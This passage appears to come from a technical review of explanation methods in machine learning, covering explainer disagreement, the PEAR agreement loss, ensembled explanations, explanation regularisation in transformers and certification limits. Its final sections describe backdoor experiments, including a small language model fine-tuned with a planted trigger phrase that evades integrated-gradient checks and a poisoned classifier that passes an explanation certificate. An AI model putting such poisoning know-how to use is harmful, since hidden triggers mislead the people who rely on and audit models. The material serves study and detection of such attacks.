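The paper reports that 86% of responses about everyday practice involved arbitrary rules of thumb or no idea how to resolve a disagreement. That is 12 people, because the figure covers only the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work. Seven of the 12 had a personal rule, such as using their favourite method, and five had no answer. The other two participants proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

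### The PEAR loss

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add agreement to the training objective. Their method is called PEAR, for "post hoc explainer agreement regularizer". It is an explanation loss, but the target for one method's scores is the other method's scores, so nobody has to annotate anything. For two explanation methods applied to the same prediction, the loss is:

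total loss = (1 − λ) × prediction loss − λ × (μ × Spearman + (1 − μ) × Pearson)

Here λ lies between 0 and 1, and μ sets the relative weight of the Pearson and Spearman correlation coefficients. Pearson's coefficient is calculated from the raw scores, and Spearman's applies the same calculation to their ranks.

The four-feature example shows why the researchers use both correlations. The Pearson correlation is 0.93, because the large negative score that both methods give x₂ dominates the calculation. The Spearman correlation is only 0.4, because the methods order the smaller scores differently. The Spearman correlation can also be the higher of the two. It is 1 for two explanations whose scores have the same sizes but opposite signs, although they give opposite directions for every feature's effect.

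The paper has a plus sign before the second λ, which would make training reduce agreement, so the formula here uses a minus sign instead. Suppose the prediction loss is 0.30, λ is 0.5 and μ is 0.75. The weighted correlation in the example is then 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.93 = 0.53.

| | Total loss now | Total loss with perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Minus sign | −0.12 | −0.35 |
| Plus sign, as printed | 0.42 | 0.65 |

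Training lowers the total, so only the version with the minus sign rewards agreement. A negative total does no harm, since only changes in it affect training. The experiments did raise agreement, so the researchers presumably used the minus sign or something equivalent. The printed formulas for the two correlations also fail to subtract the average in the denominator, so they give two identical rankings of four features a correlation of 0.17 instead of 1. Anyone implementing the method from the paper should correct both formulas, and can compare the result with the researchers' package, *pear xai* (2023).

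Training needs derivatives of the explanations, which rules out LIME and the usual forms of SHAP. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose input gradients and integrated gradients. They describe integrated gradients as the average gradient along a path to the input. They reason that the easiest way to make the gradient at the input match that average is to keep the gradient constant along the path, which would make the network more like a linear model. This argument does not hold if integrated gradients also multiplies the average gradient by each feature's distance from the baseline, as it usually does, because the two methods can then rank features differently even in a linear model. Anyone implementing the method should therefore state which version they use.

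Ranks are also hard to train on because their derivative is usually zero, as it is for word selection in REFER. PEAR replaces whole-number ranks with "soft" ranks, decimals that change smoothly with the scores. Two features with almost equal scores might get soft ranks of 1.4 and 1.6 instead of 1 and 2, and training can then push them apart or swap them.

### Agreement and accuracy on three datasets

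Schwarzschild and colleagues tested PEAR on three tabular datasets, covering bank marketing, Californian housing and electricity. Each dataset had six or seven features and two classes to predict. The networks were small, with three hidden layers of 100 units each.

On the housing data, with λ = 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods in the loss rose from 87% to 96% on test cases. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. The seven features form 21 pairs, so SmoothGrad and LIME went from ranking about 12 pairs in the same order, barely more than chance, to about 17.

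SmoothGrad, which averages input gradients, is closely related to the two gradient methods in PEAR's loss. LIME and SHAP provide a more independent check because they use only the network's outputs. Agreement between LIME and SHAP also rose as λ increased on all three datasets, so the effect extended beyond the methods in the loss.

The next table gives test accuracy with μ = 0.75, the setting for most of the experiments.

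| | Bank marketing | Californian housing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.4% | 81.5% | 73.3% |
| Network, λ = 0 | 79.1% | 84.9% | 81.3% |
| Network, λ = 0.25 | 79.3% | 83.6% | 80.5% |
| Network, λ = 0.5 | 79.0% | 83.2% | 80.1% |
| Network, λ = 0.75 | 77.9% | 82.5% | 79.0% |

At λ = 0.5, accuracy falls by at most 1.7 percentage points, which Schwarzschild and colleagues consider acceptable because the networks still beat logistic regression. Logistic regression needs no separate explanation method, so the network's higher accuracy is the only reason to accept its extra complexity. That advantage shrinks by about half on the housing data, from 3.3 points to 1.6, and almost not at all on the bank data.

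The paper's trade-off plots show every PEAR network as more accurate than logistic regression, but in its full results, the network trained on the housing data with λ = 0.5 and only the Pearson term reached 80.3%, below the linear model's 81.5%. On the electricity data, the Pearson term alone had almost no effect on accuracy, while the Spearman term reduced it more. A developer would therefore have to tune both weights for each dataset. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the networks with λ of 0.5 or more trained for 50 passes through the data and the others for 30.

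Neural networks are not the usual choice for tables of this kind. Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, and found strong agreement between explanation methods even though it was trained without any special loss. PEAR networks showed higher agreement only in some cases.

### Adding features that carry no information

The methods might agree because PEAR has made them all uninformative. To test this, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones, then counted how often an explanation's top five features included at least one of them. A random ranking would do so more than 98% of the time.

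| | Without PEAR | With PEAR, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, LIME | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Electricity, SHAP | 16.0% | 9.5% |
| Bank marketing, LIME | 30.4% | 25.1% |
| Bank marketing, SmoothGrad | 43.1% | 0.1% |
| Californian housing, LIME | 22.6% | 21.2% |
| Californian housing, SHAP | 8.7% | 20.4% |

Across the three datasets and six methods, the rate fell in 12 of 18 comparisons, rose in five and stayed at zero in one. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that PEAR does not corrupt the explanations. But all five increases were on the housing data, where PEAR also reduced accuracy the most. Four of them were about a percentage point, but SHAP's rate more than doubled. The large rise in agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME comes from the same dataset.

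The test also assumes that the networks ignore junk features. But a network can overfit to accidental patterns in random numbers, and an explanation that ranks a junk feature highly is then faithful. The drop from 43.1% to 0.1% could mean that SmoothGrad became more accurate, or that the network stopped using noise. Retraining without the junk features, or shuffling their values and checking whether the output changes, would help to show which happened.

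More importantly, the test does not measure whether the real features are ranked correctly. Suppose a network depends mostly on income and a little on age, but after training with PEAR every method ranks age first. The methods would agree perfectly and no junk feature would appear in the top five, yet the explanation would be wrong about the most important feature. Ruling this out requires a network whose true dependence on each feature is known, or direct tests that change one feature at a time.

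### Agreement and linearity

Schwarzschild and colleagues expected PEAR to make networks more linear. To test this, they took ten planes through the input space, each passing through three data points. They computed the network's output, before its conversion to a probability, across these planes and fitted a linear regression to it. On the electricity data, the average error of the linear fit fell as λ rose. Contour lines on the planes also became straighter, and at λ = 0.95 they often resembled those of a linear model.

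They then asked whether any method that makes a network more linear would also improve agreement. As a control, they trained networks without PEAR but with increasing weight decay, which keeps the parameters small. The error of the linear fit fell about as much as it had with PEAR, but agreement hardly improved. They concluded that making a network more linear is not enough by itself to improve agreement.

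The control is weaker than it looks because weight decay tends to make a network's outputs smaller, and the paper describes the error as a plain average with no adjustment for output size. Halving every output would halve this error without making the surface any straighter, so the measure may overstate how linear the networks with weight decay were. Dividing the error by the spread of the outputs on each plane would make the comparison fairer.

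If PEAR works by making the network simpler, the explanations may deserve more trust, because methods based on local linear approximations are more accurate when the function is close to linear. But PEAR would then not settle disagreements between explanations of the original network, because it replaces that network with one that may use the features differently.

Schwarzschild and colleagues present agreement as a sanity check, because the choice between methods matters less if they agree. They left to later work the question of whether people make better judgements about models trained with PEAR. They may not, because disagreement is ordinarily a sign that an explanation may be unreliable. PEAR makes disagreement less common, which helps only if the explanations have also become more reliable.

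*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes CGC, a related method for images that needs only one explanation method. It uses Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps from a network's convolutional layers, and trains the network so that the heat map for an image agrees with the one for a transformed copy. Like PEAR, CGC requires no annotated pixels, so it is given no information about which parts of the image ought to matter.

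### Combining explanations after training

Combining explanations by averaging or voting leaves the network unchanged and can include explanation methods that aren't differentiable. The simplest version averages each feature's ranks across the methods. In the four-feature example, the averages are 3.5, 1, 3 and 2.5, so the combined order is x₂, x₄, x₃, x₁. Neither method produced that order, and the calculation doesn't show whether it describes the network better than the two original orders.

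*AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) combines explanations from several methods, giving more weight to methods that agree with the others. It measures agreement either by the overlap of top features or by comparing neighbourhoods. In the second version, two methods agree about a case if the same other cases are similar to it under both methods. Each method's weight is its average agreement with the rest, and the combined explanation is the weighted average of the methods' feature ranks.

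Training for agreement rewards similarity, which is not always a sign of quality. If the methods include both input times gradient and integrated gradients, these two will usually agree because their formulas are alike, and together they can outweigh a method that measures something different.

Pirie and colleagues tested the combined scores on eight datasets by using them as feature weights in a nearest-neighbour classifier. For explanations of single predictions, their weighting matched or beat a plain average on seven datasets. For explanations of a whole model, it did not significantly improve results. However, this test measures whether the scores help a different model predict the label. If the original network relied on a useless feature, a faithful explanation would give that feature a high score and do badly on the test.

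An erasure test is more direct. Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) ran one on ten explanation methods in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, hiding the highest-ranked small square patches of each image. They compared simple averaging with four voting rules, including the Borda count, in which every method gives each patch points according to its rank and the patch with the most points wins.

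The voting rules assume that each ranking is a noisy copy of one true ranking, and that large errors are much rarer than small ones. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried a filtered version, which combines only the smallest set of top explanations whose distances from the combined ranking fit this assumption. The table gives accuracy after hiding the 20 top-ranked patches, so lower values are better.

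| | ImageNet photographs | Skin images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Simple average | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Voting, all ten methods | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| Voting, filtered | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.48 to 0.49 |

Combining all ten methods was usually no better than using the best one, and simple averaging was worse on both datasets because bad explanations pull the average away from the good ones. Filtering helped, but not on every measure. When Xu and colleagues counted how often the prediction stayed the same, rather than how often it was correct, the best single method did better on ImageNet than any filtered vote (0.34 against 0.37 to 0.43, where lower is better). They do not say how they order the explanations before choosing the top ones. If the order depends on the same hiding test, some of the gain comes from discarding methods already known to do badly on it.

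*ConsensusXAI* (2026) instead groups heat maps for separate concepts that a network has learned and merges them into one map. For text summaries, *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) explores whether explaining a document in segments reduces disagreement. Shorter segments have fewer features to rank, which can increase measured agreement by chance, so any improvement has to be larger than that increase.

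All these approaches treat agreement as a sign that an explanation is right. Some evidence for this comes from agreement between models rather than methods. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) took sets of equally accurate models and compared their explanations with the process that had generated the data. Agreement between the models' SHAP rankings had a correlation of 0.79 with how well the explanations matched the true strength of each feature's effect, but only 0.33 with how well they matched its direction. For LIME, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.22. If the same holds between methods, their agreement would be a reasonable guide to which features matter but a poor guide to whether those features raise or lower the prediction. A builder can check the direction without an explanation method by raising a feature's value in many cases and recording which way the output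 moves.

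## Checking whether the model or only its explanation has changed

Penalties on explanations usually change the explanations, as they did with CREX and with the hate speech classifier that Eilertsen and colleagues trained. But the agreement scores in both cases came from guided attributions, and training can change a network's explanations without changing its predictions. Other measurements are needed to tell whether the network's reliance on its inputs changed.

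### What a penalty on one layer can miss

Most recent text classifiers are transformers, which process a text in a stack of layers. Each layer gives every word position a new vector (a list of numbers) by mixing the vectors from the layer below, and attention weights set the proportions. So after the first layer, the vector at the position of "ruins" also contains information from other words.

Suppose a network with two layers reads only the words "ruins" and "sequel" and mixes them like this:

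| | Share from the "ruins" position | Share from the "sequel" position |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: new vector at "ruins" | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Layer 1: new vector at "sequel" | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Layer 2: vector used for the prediction | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The attention weights in the top layer give "ruins" a score of 0.9, but only a fifth of the vector at that position came from the word "ruins". The rest came from "sequel". Multiplying through both layers gives "ruins" 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and "sequel" 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.82. If a reader marked only "ruins", a penalty on top-layer attention would be small even though the network took most of its information from "sequel".

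Top-layer attention is a local explanation method, because it measures how a single layer uses its inputs. A global method scores the original words using all or most of the layers. Attention rollout, for example, applies the multiplication above across the whole stack. It also counts half of each new vector as a copy of the old one, because transformers have connections that carry vectors past the attention step. Input times gradient is also global, because the derivative passes through every layer.

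Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, use the derivative of rollout to explain why this matters for training. If *a*ₗ stands for the rollout scores at layer *l*, *h*ₗ for that layer's vectors and ρ for the rule that computes the scores, then:

∂aₗ/∂θ = (∂ρ/∂hₗ)(∂hₗ/∂θ) + (∂ρ/∂hₗ₋₁)(∂hₗ₋₁/∂θ) + (∂ρ/∂aₗ₋₁)(∂aₗ₋₁/∂θ)

The last term contains the same derivative for the layer below, and so on down to the bottom layer. Top-layer attention has no such term, so a penalty on it does not penalise the lower layers for mixing in unmarked words. The penalty can still alter those layers, because their vectors influence the top layer's weights.

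### Three checks

A builder can look for a change in reliance in three ways:

1. Compute non-guided attributions and see whether they also moved towards the rationales.
2. Compare the change with the variation between random seeds.
3. Remove marked and unmarked words from the input and see which removals change the output.

The comparison with random seeds is necessary because retraining alone can change explanations a great deal, as Watson and colleagues found with chest X-rays. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained 15 networks for each setting. For each text, they randomly chose pairs of networks, either two ordinary ones or one ordinary and one penalised, and computed the Kendall correlation between their explanations. This is the share of word pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. If both kinds of pair have similar correlations, the penalty changed the explanations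 no more than a new seed would.

Word removal needs only the network's outputs. Let ŷ be the label the network predicts for the full text *x*. The two usual measures for a chosen set of words are:

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without the chosen words)

sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | the chosen words alone)

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency indicate that the prediction depends on the chosen words. In the example review, "Clumsy plot ruins this sequel", a reader marked the first three words. The last two rows of the table show invented results for two networks after training with a penalty on attention.

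| | Full review | Without the marked words | Marked words alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training with the penalty | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| After: only the explanation changed | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| After: reliance changed | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

Both penalised networks might put nearly all their top-layer attention on the marked words, but only the one in the last row needs those words for its prediction.

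Removing the words that people marked tests whether the network relies on them, whereas removing the words that an explanation ranks highest tests whether that explanation is faithful. A network that depends on "sequel" can pass the second test if its explanation ranks "sequel" first. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) accordingly reports agreement with annotators separately from comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

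The raw drops also depend on what the network predicts for an empty text. If an empty text gets a probability of 0.50 for "negative", the largest possible drop in the example is 0.42. If it gets 0.90, the largest is 0.02, however much the network relies on the marked words. Ferreira and colleagues use normalised versions that correct for this. With the 0.50 baseline, normalised comprehensiveness before training is 0.12 / 0.42 = 0.29. Their printed formula for normalised sufficiency probably contains a misprint, because its denominator becomes zero when the chosen words reproduce the full prediction.

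Removing words also creates unusual texts, which can distort the results. Eilertsen and colleagues found negative sufficiency, meaning that their classifier was more confident when given only the highlighted words than when given the whole post. They suggest that the other words had interfered with the classification. The classifier may also be overconfident on fragments. It is easier to tell a change in reliance from a reaction to broken text when researchers run the same removals on an ordinary network and a penalised one, and also remove equal numbers of random words for comparison.

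### Guiding a sentiment classifier in three ways

Ferreira and colleagues applied the first two checks to a sentiment classifier in a study published at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, in January 2025. They trained BigBird-RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on 6,920 passages from film reviews, each about 25 tokens (words or parts of words) long. They used three explanation methods in the loss: top-layer attention, rollout and input times gradient.

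For the checks, they added two global methods that are too slow to use during training. ALTI extends rollout by using vector sizes as well as attention weights. DecompX tracks each word's contribution through every component of the transformer layers, and can include the classification head (the final part of the network, which turns a vector into a prediction). In word-removal tests on the unpenalised classifier, ALTI and both versions of DecompX were the most faithful methods.

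The researchers tried two training objectives. Joint training minimises the usual weighted sum of prediction loss and explanation loss, with λ set to 1. Constrained training instead puts an upper limit *b* on the explanation loss:

minimise L_pred(θ) subject to L_expl(θ) ≤ b

To set the limit *b*, they first trained networks on the explanation loss alone and chose a value close to the lowest loss reached. They then used Lagrangian relaxation, which adds μ × (L_expl − b) to the prediction loss and adjusts the weight μ during training. The weight grows while the explanation loss is above the limit, so training cannot improve predictions by leaving the explanation loss high.

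The table gives the average agreement between attributions and rationales on passages held back from training. Agreement is the probability, in per cent, that a random marked word scores higher than a random unmarked one, so chance is 50. Bold figures are for guided attributions. The last column gives the F1 score for classification on the test set.

| Training | Attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX with head | DecompX without head | Test F1 |
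|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 | 94.4 |
| Joint, attention | **78.6** | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 94.3 |
| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | **28.7** | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 | 94.1 |
| Joint, input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | **53.8** | 61.7 | 58.0 | 57.6 | 94.1 |
| Constrained, attention | **87.6** | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 |
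| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | **89.1** | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 81.3 | 91.1 |
| Constrained, input × gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | **81.5** | 74.8 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 91.6 |

With joint training on attention, the guided score rose by 43 points, while the score for DecompX with the classification head barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4. Someone who looked only at the attention weights would conclude that the network had learned to use the marked words. When each layer was scored separately, agreement had improved only in the top layer, where the loss measured it. Kendall correlations also showed little change outside attention. For every other method, the jointly trained networks' explanations were about as similar to those of ordinary networks as two ordinary networks' explanations were to each other.

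ALTI is a partial exception, since its score rose from 59.0 to 64.5. Ferreira and colleagues call this a small effect, but it is larger than differences between seeds would explain. ALTI's calculation includes the top layer's attention, so the rise may partly reflect the same local change. However, rollout also includes that layer, and its score did not change.

Joint training on rollout barely changed any scores, including the guided one. Joint training on input times gradient raised its guided score by only 3 points. It raised the attention score by 9 points, but that score varied widely between seeds. The DecompX scores stayed about the same. The networks had not reduced the explanation loss very far. For rollout it stayed at 0.064, twice the 0.032 that networks reached when trained on the explanation loss alone. The researchers had selected their settings by prediction loss, and reducing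 the rollout loss made predictions worse. When they raised λ as high as 100, the explanation loss fell to its minimum, but the prediction loss rose, more for rollout than for attention.

### Why the constraint and the global method were both needed

Constrained training on attention met the limit, but both DecompX scores fell slightly. Even under a very strong penalty on top-layer attention, the network can still mix in unmarked words in lower layers. Constrained training on rollout raised every score in the table and improved agreement in all the layers. Training on input times gradient had a weaker effect on the other methods, raising the DecompX scores by three to seven points.

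Under rollout guidance, ALTI's score rose from 59.0 to 87.9, the most of any non-guided method, but this is the least independent evidence because ALTI combines layers in much the same way as rollout. The DecompX scores are more persuasive. They rose from 57.5 to 81.3 without the head and from 58.5 to 76.9 with it.

Networks trained on the explanation loss alone never saw the labels, so they had not learned to classify anything. With rollout guidance they still scored 88.2 on ALTI and 77.1 on DecompX with the head, about the same as the constrained networks. With attention guidance they scored 78.2 on ALTI. A network whose output means nothing can therefore show high agreement on non-guided methods, much as explanations can pass PEAR's junk-feature test and still rank the real features wrongly. The constrained rollout networks did classify well, with an F1 score of 91.1, so their scores are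 more meaningful. But Ferreira and colleagues ran the word-removal test only on the unpenalised classifier. Removing marked and unmarked words from the constrained networks' inputs would have tested the change in reliance directly.

The change lowered F1 by 3.3 points with rollout guidance, far more than the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation below one point. Constrained training on input times gradient was also unstable, and only about one run in three reduced both losses. The researchers trained extra networks until they had 15 successful ones, so the table leaves out the failed runs, which were most of the attempts.

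### Reliance and accuracy on outside data

If marked words generalise better than unmarked ones, networks that rely on them should do better on reviews from other sources. Ferreira and colleagues tested this on four collections. The table gives the mean F1 score and standard deviation over 15 seeds.

| Training | Annotated film reviews | IMDb film reviews | Yelp business reviews | Amazon film and TV reviews |
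|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 91.2 ± 1.6 | 94.4 ± 1.0 | 83.9 ± 0.9 |
| Joint, attention | 93.1 ± 2.4 | 91.9 ± 1.1 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 84.1 ± 0.6 |
| Joint, rollout | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.0 | 94.8 ± 0.7 | 84.2 ± 0.5 |
| Constrained, attention | 90.6 ± 4.8 | 90.7 ± 2.2 | 94.5 ± 1.3 | 83.4 ± 1.1 |
| Constrained, rollout | 89.6 ± 2.7 | 89.2 ± 0.9 | 92.4 ± 0.8 | 81.4 ± 0.8 |

Joint training on attention gave the best results overall, although the non-guided attributions showed little sign that it had changed how much the networks relied on the marked words. The gains were between 0.2 and 2.1 points, and only the gain on Yelp was more than two standard errors from zero. They arose mostly because fewer networks did very badly. The constrained rollout networks showed the strongest evidence of greater reliance on marked words, but did worse than the unpenalised networks on all four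 collections.

The researchers also found no clear relationship between an individual network's agreement with rationales and its performance on outside data, whether they measured agreement on familiar passages or on the outside reviews. They conclude that earlier work overstated the link between explanation losses and reliance on marked words, and that greater reliance on those words does not seem to cause the improvements on new data.

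The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker than the table suggests. Constrained rollout training lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on familiar passages but only 1.4 to 2.5 points on the outside collections. So the networks became worse classifiers in general, without losing any extra accuracy on unfamiliar text. The training target may be partly responsible, because it requires equal weight on every marked word. If the rationale is "a dull mess", the network has to use "a" as much as "dull". A looser target that only required the network to rely on the rationale as a whole might reduce accuracy less.

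### Limits of the study

Ferreira and colleagues tested one pretrained model on one task. They think other tasks are unlikely to give different results, but the Decoy MNIST experiment gives a reason to doubt this. There, joint training with an input-gradient penalty did change what the network relied on. The grey squares were a strong shortcut, entirely separate from the digit, so the network had much to gain from ignoring them and could do so without losing evidence from the digit. Short passages from film reviews may contain no comparable shortcut.

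Another weakness is that the researchers derived the training rationales from the dataset with a heuristic, instead of asking annotators to mark the reasons for each label. If the heuristic marks uninformative words, forcing a network to use them will reduce accuracy, and the constrained networks would lose the most.

Measurements on outside data were also limited. ALTI and DecompX need too much memory or time for long texts, so the researchers could not run them on the annotated film reviews, which average 786 tokens. Instead, they used 50 shorter Yelp reviews and corrected rationales drafted by a language model. On these, constrained rollout training raised DecompX with the head from 59.5 to 65.5, about a third of the improvement on familiar passages. The increased reliance on marked words seems to carry over only partly to new text.

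### Planted shortcuts in reviews

Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, come closest to a replication. They trained two other language models, BERT and DeBERTa, with attention penalties on sentiment, hate speech and stance detection (deciding whether a text supports or opposes something). Their non-guided method was SHAP, which does not depend on where in the network a change takes place. When a network's attention agreed better with the rationales, its SHAP explanations did not. This supports the finding of Ferreira and colleagues across more tasks and models.

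A further experiment by Herrewijnen and colleagues complicates this. They took 500 film reviews and planted a shortcut in a quarter, half or three quarters of them by changing the punctuation, so that every sentence ended with an exclamation mark in positive reviews and a question mark in negative ones. They then tested the networks on unmodified reviews and on reviews with the punctuation swapped, which a network that relies on punctuation will get wrong. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three seeds, using the loss function they examined most closely for each model.

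| | Swapped: 25% planted | Swapped: 50% | Swapped: 75% | Unmodified: 25% | Unmodified: 50% | Unmodified: 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no penalty | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| BERT, human rationales | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa, no penalty | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| DeBERTa, human rationales | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

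The penalty changed BERT's behaviour. On unmodified reviews, BERT improved from 0.55 to 0.83 when trained on the most heavily planted data, and placebo rationales helped much less. But when the punctuation contradicted the text, BERT still followed the punctuation almost every time. It had learned to use the words when the punctuation cue was missing, but the penalty hadn't stopped it from using the cue.

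The results call for some caution because the experiments used only three seeds and some DeBERTa settings have identical scores in all nine columns of the full table. For example, human and placebo rationales have the same scores under one of the loss functions. Either the penalty had no effect in those settings or the table contains a copying error.

The SHAP agreement scores did not reflect the change in behaviour. One likely reason is that the score compares all the marked words with all the unmarked ones. A long review has hundreds of words but perhaps 30 punctuation marks at the ends of sentences, so the score would hardly change even if their attributions fell to zero. The share of attribution on punctuation would be a more sensitive measure. For the same reason, the flat DecompX scores after joint attention training are good evidence against a broad shift towards marked words, but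 do not rule out a narrow change, such as weaker reliance on a few misleading words.

### Separating the evidence in images

Images make it easier to test reliance directly, because researchers can build them from parts. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to recognise the clothing. They planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that usually went with the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. They compared four uses of the clothing's outline as a rationale:

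- Sufficiency trains the network to classify the clothing with everything else removed.
- Uncertainty discourages confident answers when the clothing is missing, like CREX's uncertain loss.
- Invariance penalises input gradients outside the clothing.
- Alignment trains the gradient map to match the clothing's outline.

To measure reliance, the researchers showed the trained networks either the clothing alone or the shortcut alone, and subtracted the accuracy on shortcuts from the accuracy on clothing. Sufficiency training produced the clearest shift towards the clothing. It also raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average when the shortcuts were random. Invariance and alignment made the explanations look better, moving up to 14 points more of the attribution onto the clothing, but they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

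A network trained on pictures of clothing alone has an advantage in a test that uses such pictures, so the accuracy with random shortcuts is the fairer comparison. Even the gains in that accuracy are probably too high, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the penalty weight for each method that gave the best accuracy on the same test images they used to report the improvement.

Their results also show why the non-guided method should not use gradients if the penalty does. The penalties acted on input gradients, and the improvement in the explanations carried over well to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which also use gradients. The improvement was weaker and less consistent with omission, LIME and SHAP. Checking a gradient penalty with SmoothGrad would therefore make it look more effective than it is.

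Dembinsky and colleagues also ran an erasure test. In the hardest background setting, sufficiency training improved accuracy and shifted the network's reliance towards the clothing, but the erasure scores fell for all six explanation methods. Erasure scores can fall when a model improves because its behaviour can become harder to explain. If a network depends entirely on a coloured square, an explanation only has to point to the square. A faithful explanation is harder to produce once the network uses several parts of the clothing and still uses some of the background.

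### What ordinary test data cannot certify

All these checks go beyond running the network on a normal test set. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) offer a proof that such a test set cannot be enough. Their separation theorem covers any measure that depends only on the inputs *X*, the labels *Y* and the model's outputs *f*(*X*) for data from a certification distribution *P*. Such measures include accuracy and calibration (whether, for example, events given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time).

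The theorem also uses a fidelity score *F*, which equals 1 when the model's sensitivity to its features matches that of a trusted reference model. In spite of its name, *F* does not measure whether an explanation is faithful. It measures how far the model's reliance on its features differs from the reference. For any gap β between 0 and 1 and any margin γ between 0 and ½, the theorem asserts that there are two models, *f* and *f*′, and two distributions, *P* and *P*′, such that:

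1. Every measure of the permitted kind gives the same result for both models on *P*.
2. *F* is 1 for *f* and at most 1 − β for *f*′.
3. On *P*′, the data the models meet in use, *f*′ is less accurate than *f* by at least γ.

The proof builds an example. Suppose two linear film classifiers are identical except that one has a large weight *W* on the word "prequel", which appears in no test review. The feature *v* is 1 when the word is present and 0 otherwise, so *W* × *v* is zero for every test review and both classifiers give the same outputs on the test set. Their fidelity scores still differ because their weights do. On reviews that do contain "prequel", the extra weight changes the predictions and accuracy falls.

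In a numerical version, Shakhovska and colleagues gave one of two otherwise identical models a weight of 8 on an unused feature. The two models made identical predictions on the test data, but on the shifted data accuracy was 0.82 for the original and 0.41 for the altered model. A second theorem extends the result to features that vary slightly in the test data, in which case the measures can differ only a little.

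Two functions can agree on one set of inputs and differ elsewhere. Equal accuracy on held-out reviews, a common shortcut in evaluation, therefore does not show whether a penalised network and an ordinary one rely on the same words.

Shakhovska and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can certify a model against such failures before deployment without access to its internal workings. This holds only if the tester is limited to data from *P*. A tester who can send the model new texts could add "prequel" to ordinary reviews and see the predictions change, without access to weights or gradients. The word-removal and punctuation tests work this way, but they require somebody to think of the right word to test.

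Explanations of clean texts can look normal even when a model has learned to respond to a planted trigger. Shakhovska and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on data with a planted trigger phrase. When the phrase was in 20% of the training texts of one class, adding it to the other class's texts led the model to misclassify 99% of them as the first class. A model trained without planted data misclassified 39%. On clean data, the usual measures and the integrated-gradient explanations both looked normal. Integrated gradients score only the words in a text, so they could not reveal a trigger that was absent from the clean texts. The researchers describe this as a boundary case, based on a single run for each amount of planted data.

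One paper presents a linear classifier of Telegram messages as a success for explanation checks. As a planted cue appeared in more of the training messages, the attack success rate rose from 28% to 88%. The distance between the model's weights and the reference, where 0 means the same direction, rose from 0.10 to 0.18. The paper's limit for this distance is 0.20, so the compromised model would have passed the explanation certificate. The list of weights that had grown the most was more informative than this single score, because half of the 20 largest increases were on features of the planted cue. A builder who read that list would know which words to insert and remove in a direct test.

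## Finding out why accuracy on new data improves

It is risky to treat higher accuracy on out-of-distribution data as evidence that a network has learned the right reasons, though researchers usually do. CREX, for example, raised accuracy on outside film reviews even without rationales. Such a gain has at least four possible causes.

| Possible cause | How it raises accuracy on new data | How to test for it |
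|---|---|---|
| Use of the rationale | The network relies more on the marked evidence, which also holds in the new data | Remove or reverse a known shortcut in the test data |
| General regularisation | The penalty makes the network fit the training data less closely, which weakens shortcuts whatever people marked | Train with placebo rationales, or with an equally strong penalty that uses no annotation |
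| Fewer bad training runs | The average rises because fewer random seeds fail | Train many networks and report the spread |
| Tuning on the shifted data | Researchers choose the penalty weight that happens to do best on the test set | Choose every setting on familiar data |

Tuning the penalty weight on the test examples can by itself raise measured accuracy. Suppose ten penalty weights all give a true accuracy of 80%, and researchers measure each one on 1,000 test examples. The standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so if the ten measurements were independent, the highest would average about 82%. An unpenalised network doesn't get this advantage because it has no penalty weight to choose.

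A placebo rationale should have the same number of marks and the same penalty weight as the real one, and differ only in content. A placebo can also lower accuracy by forcing the network to use irrelevant evidence, in which case real rationales would look good only by comparison. An experiment therefore also needs a control without any annotation.

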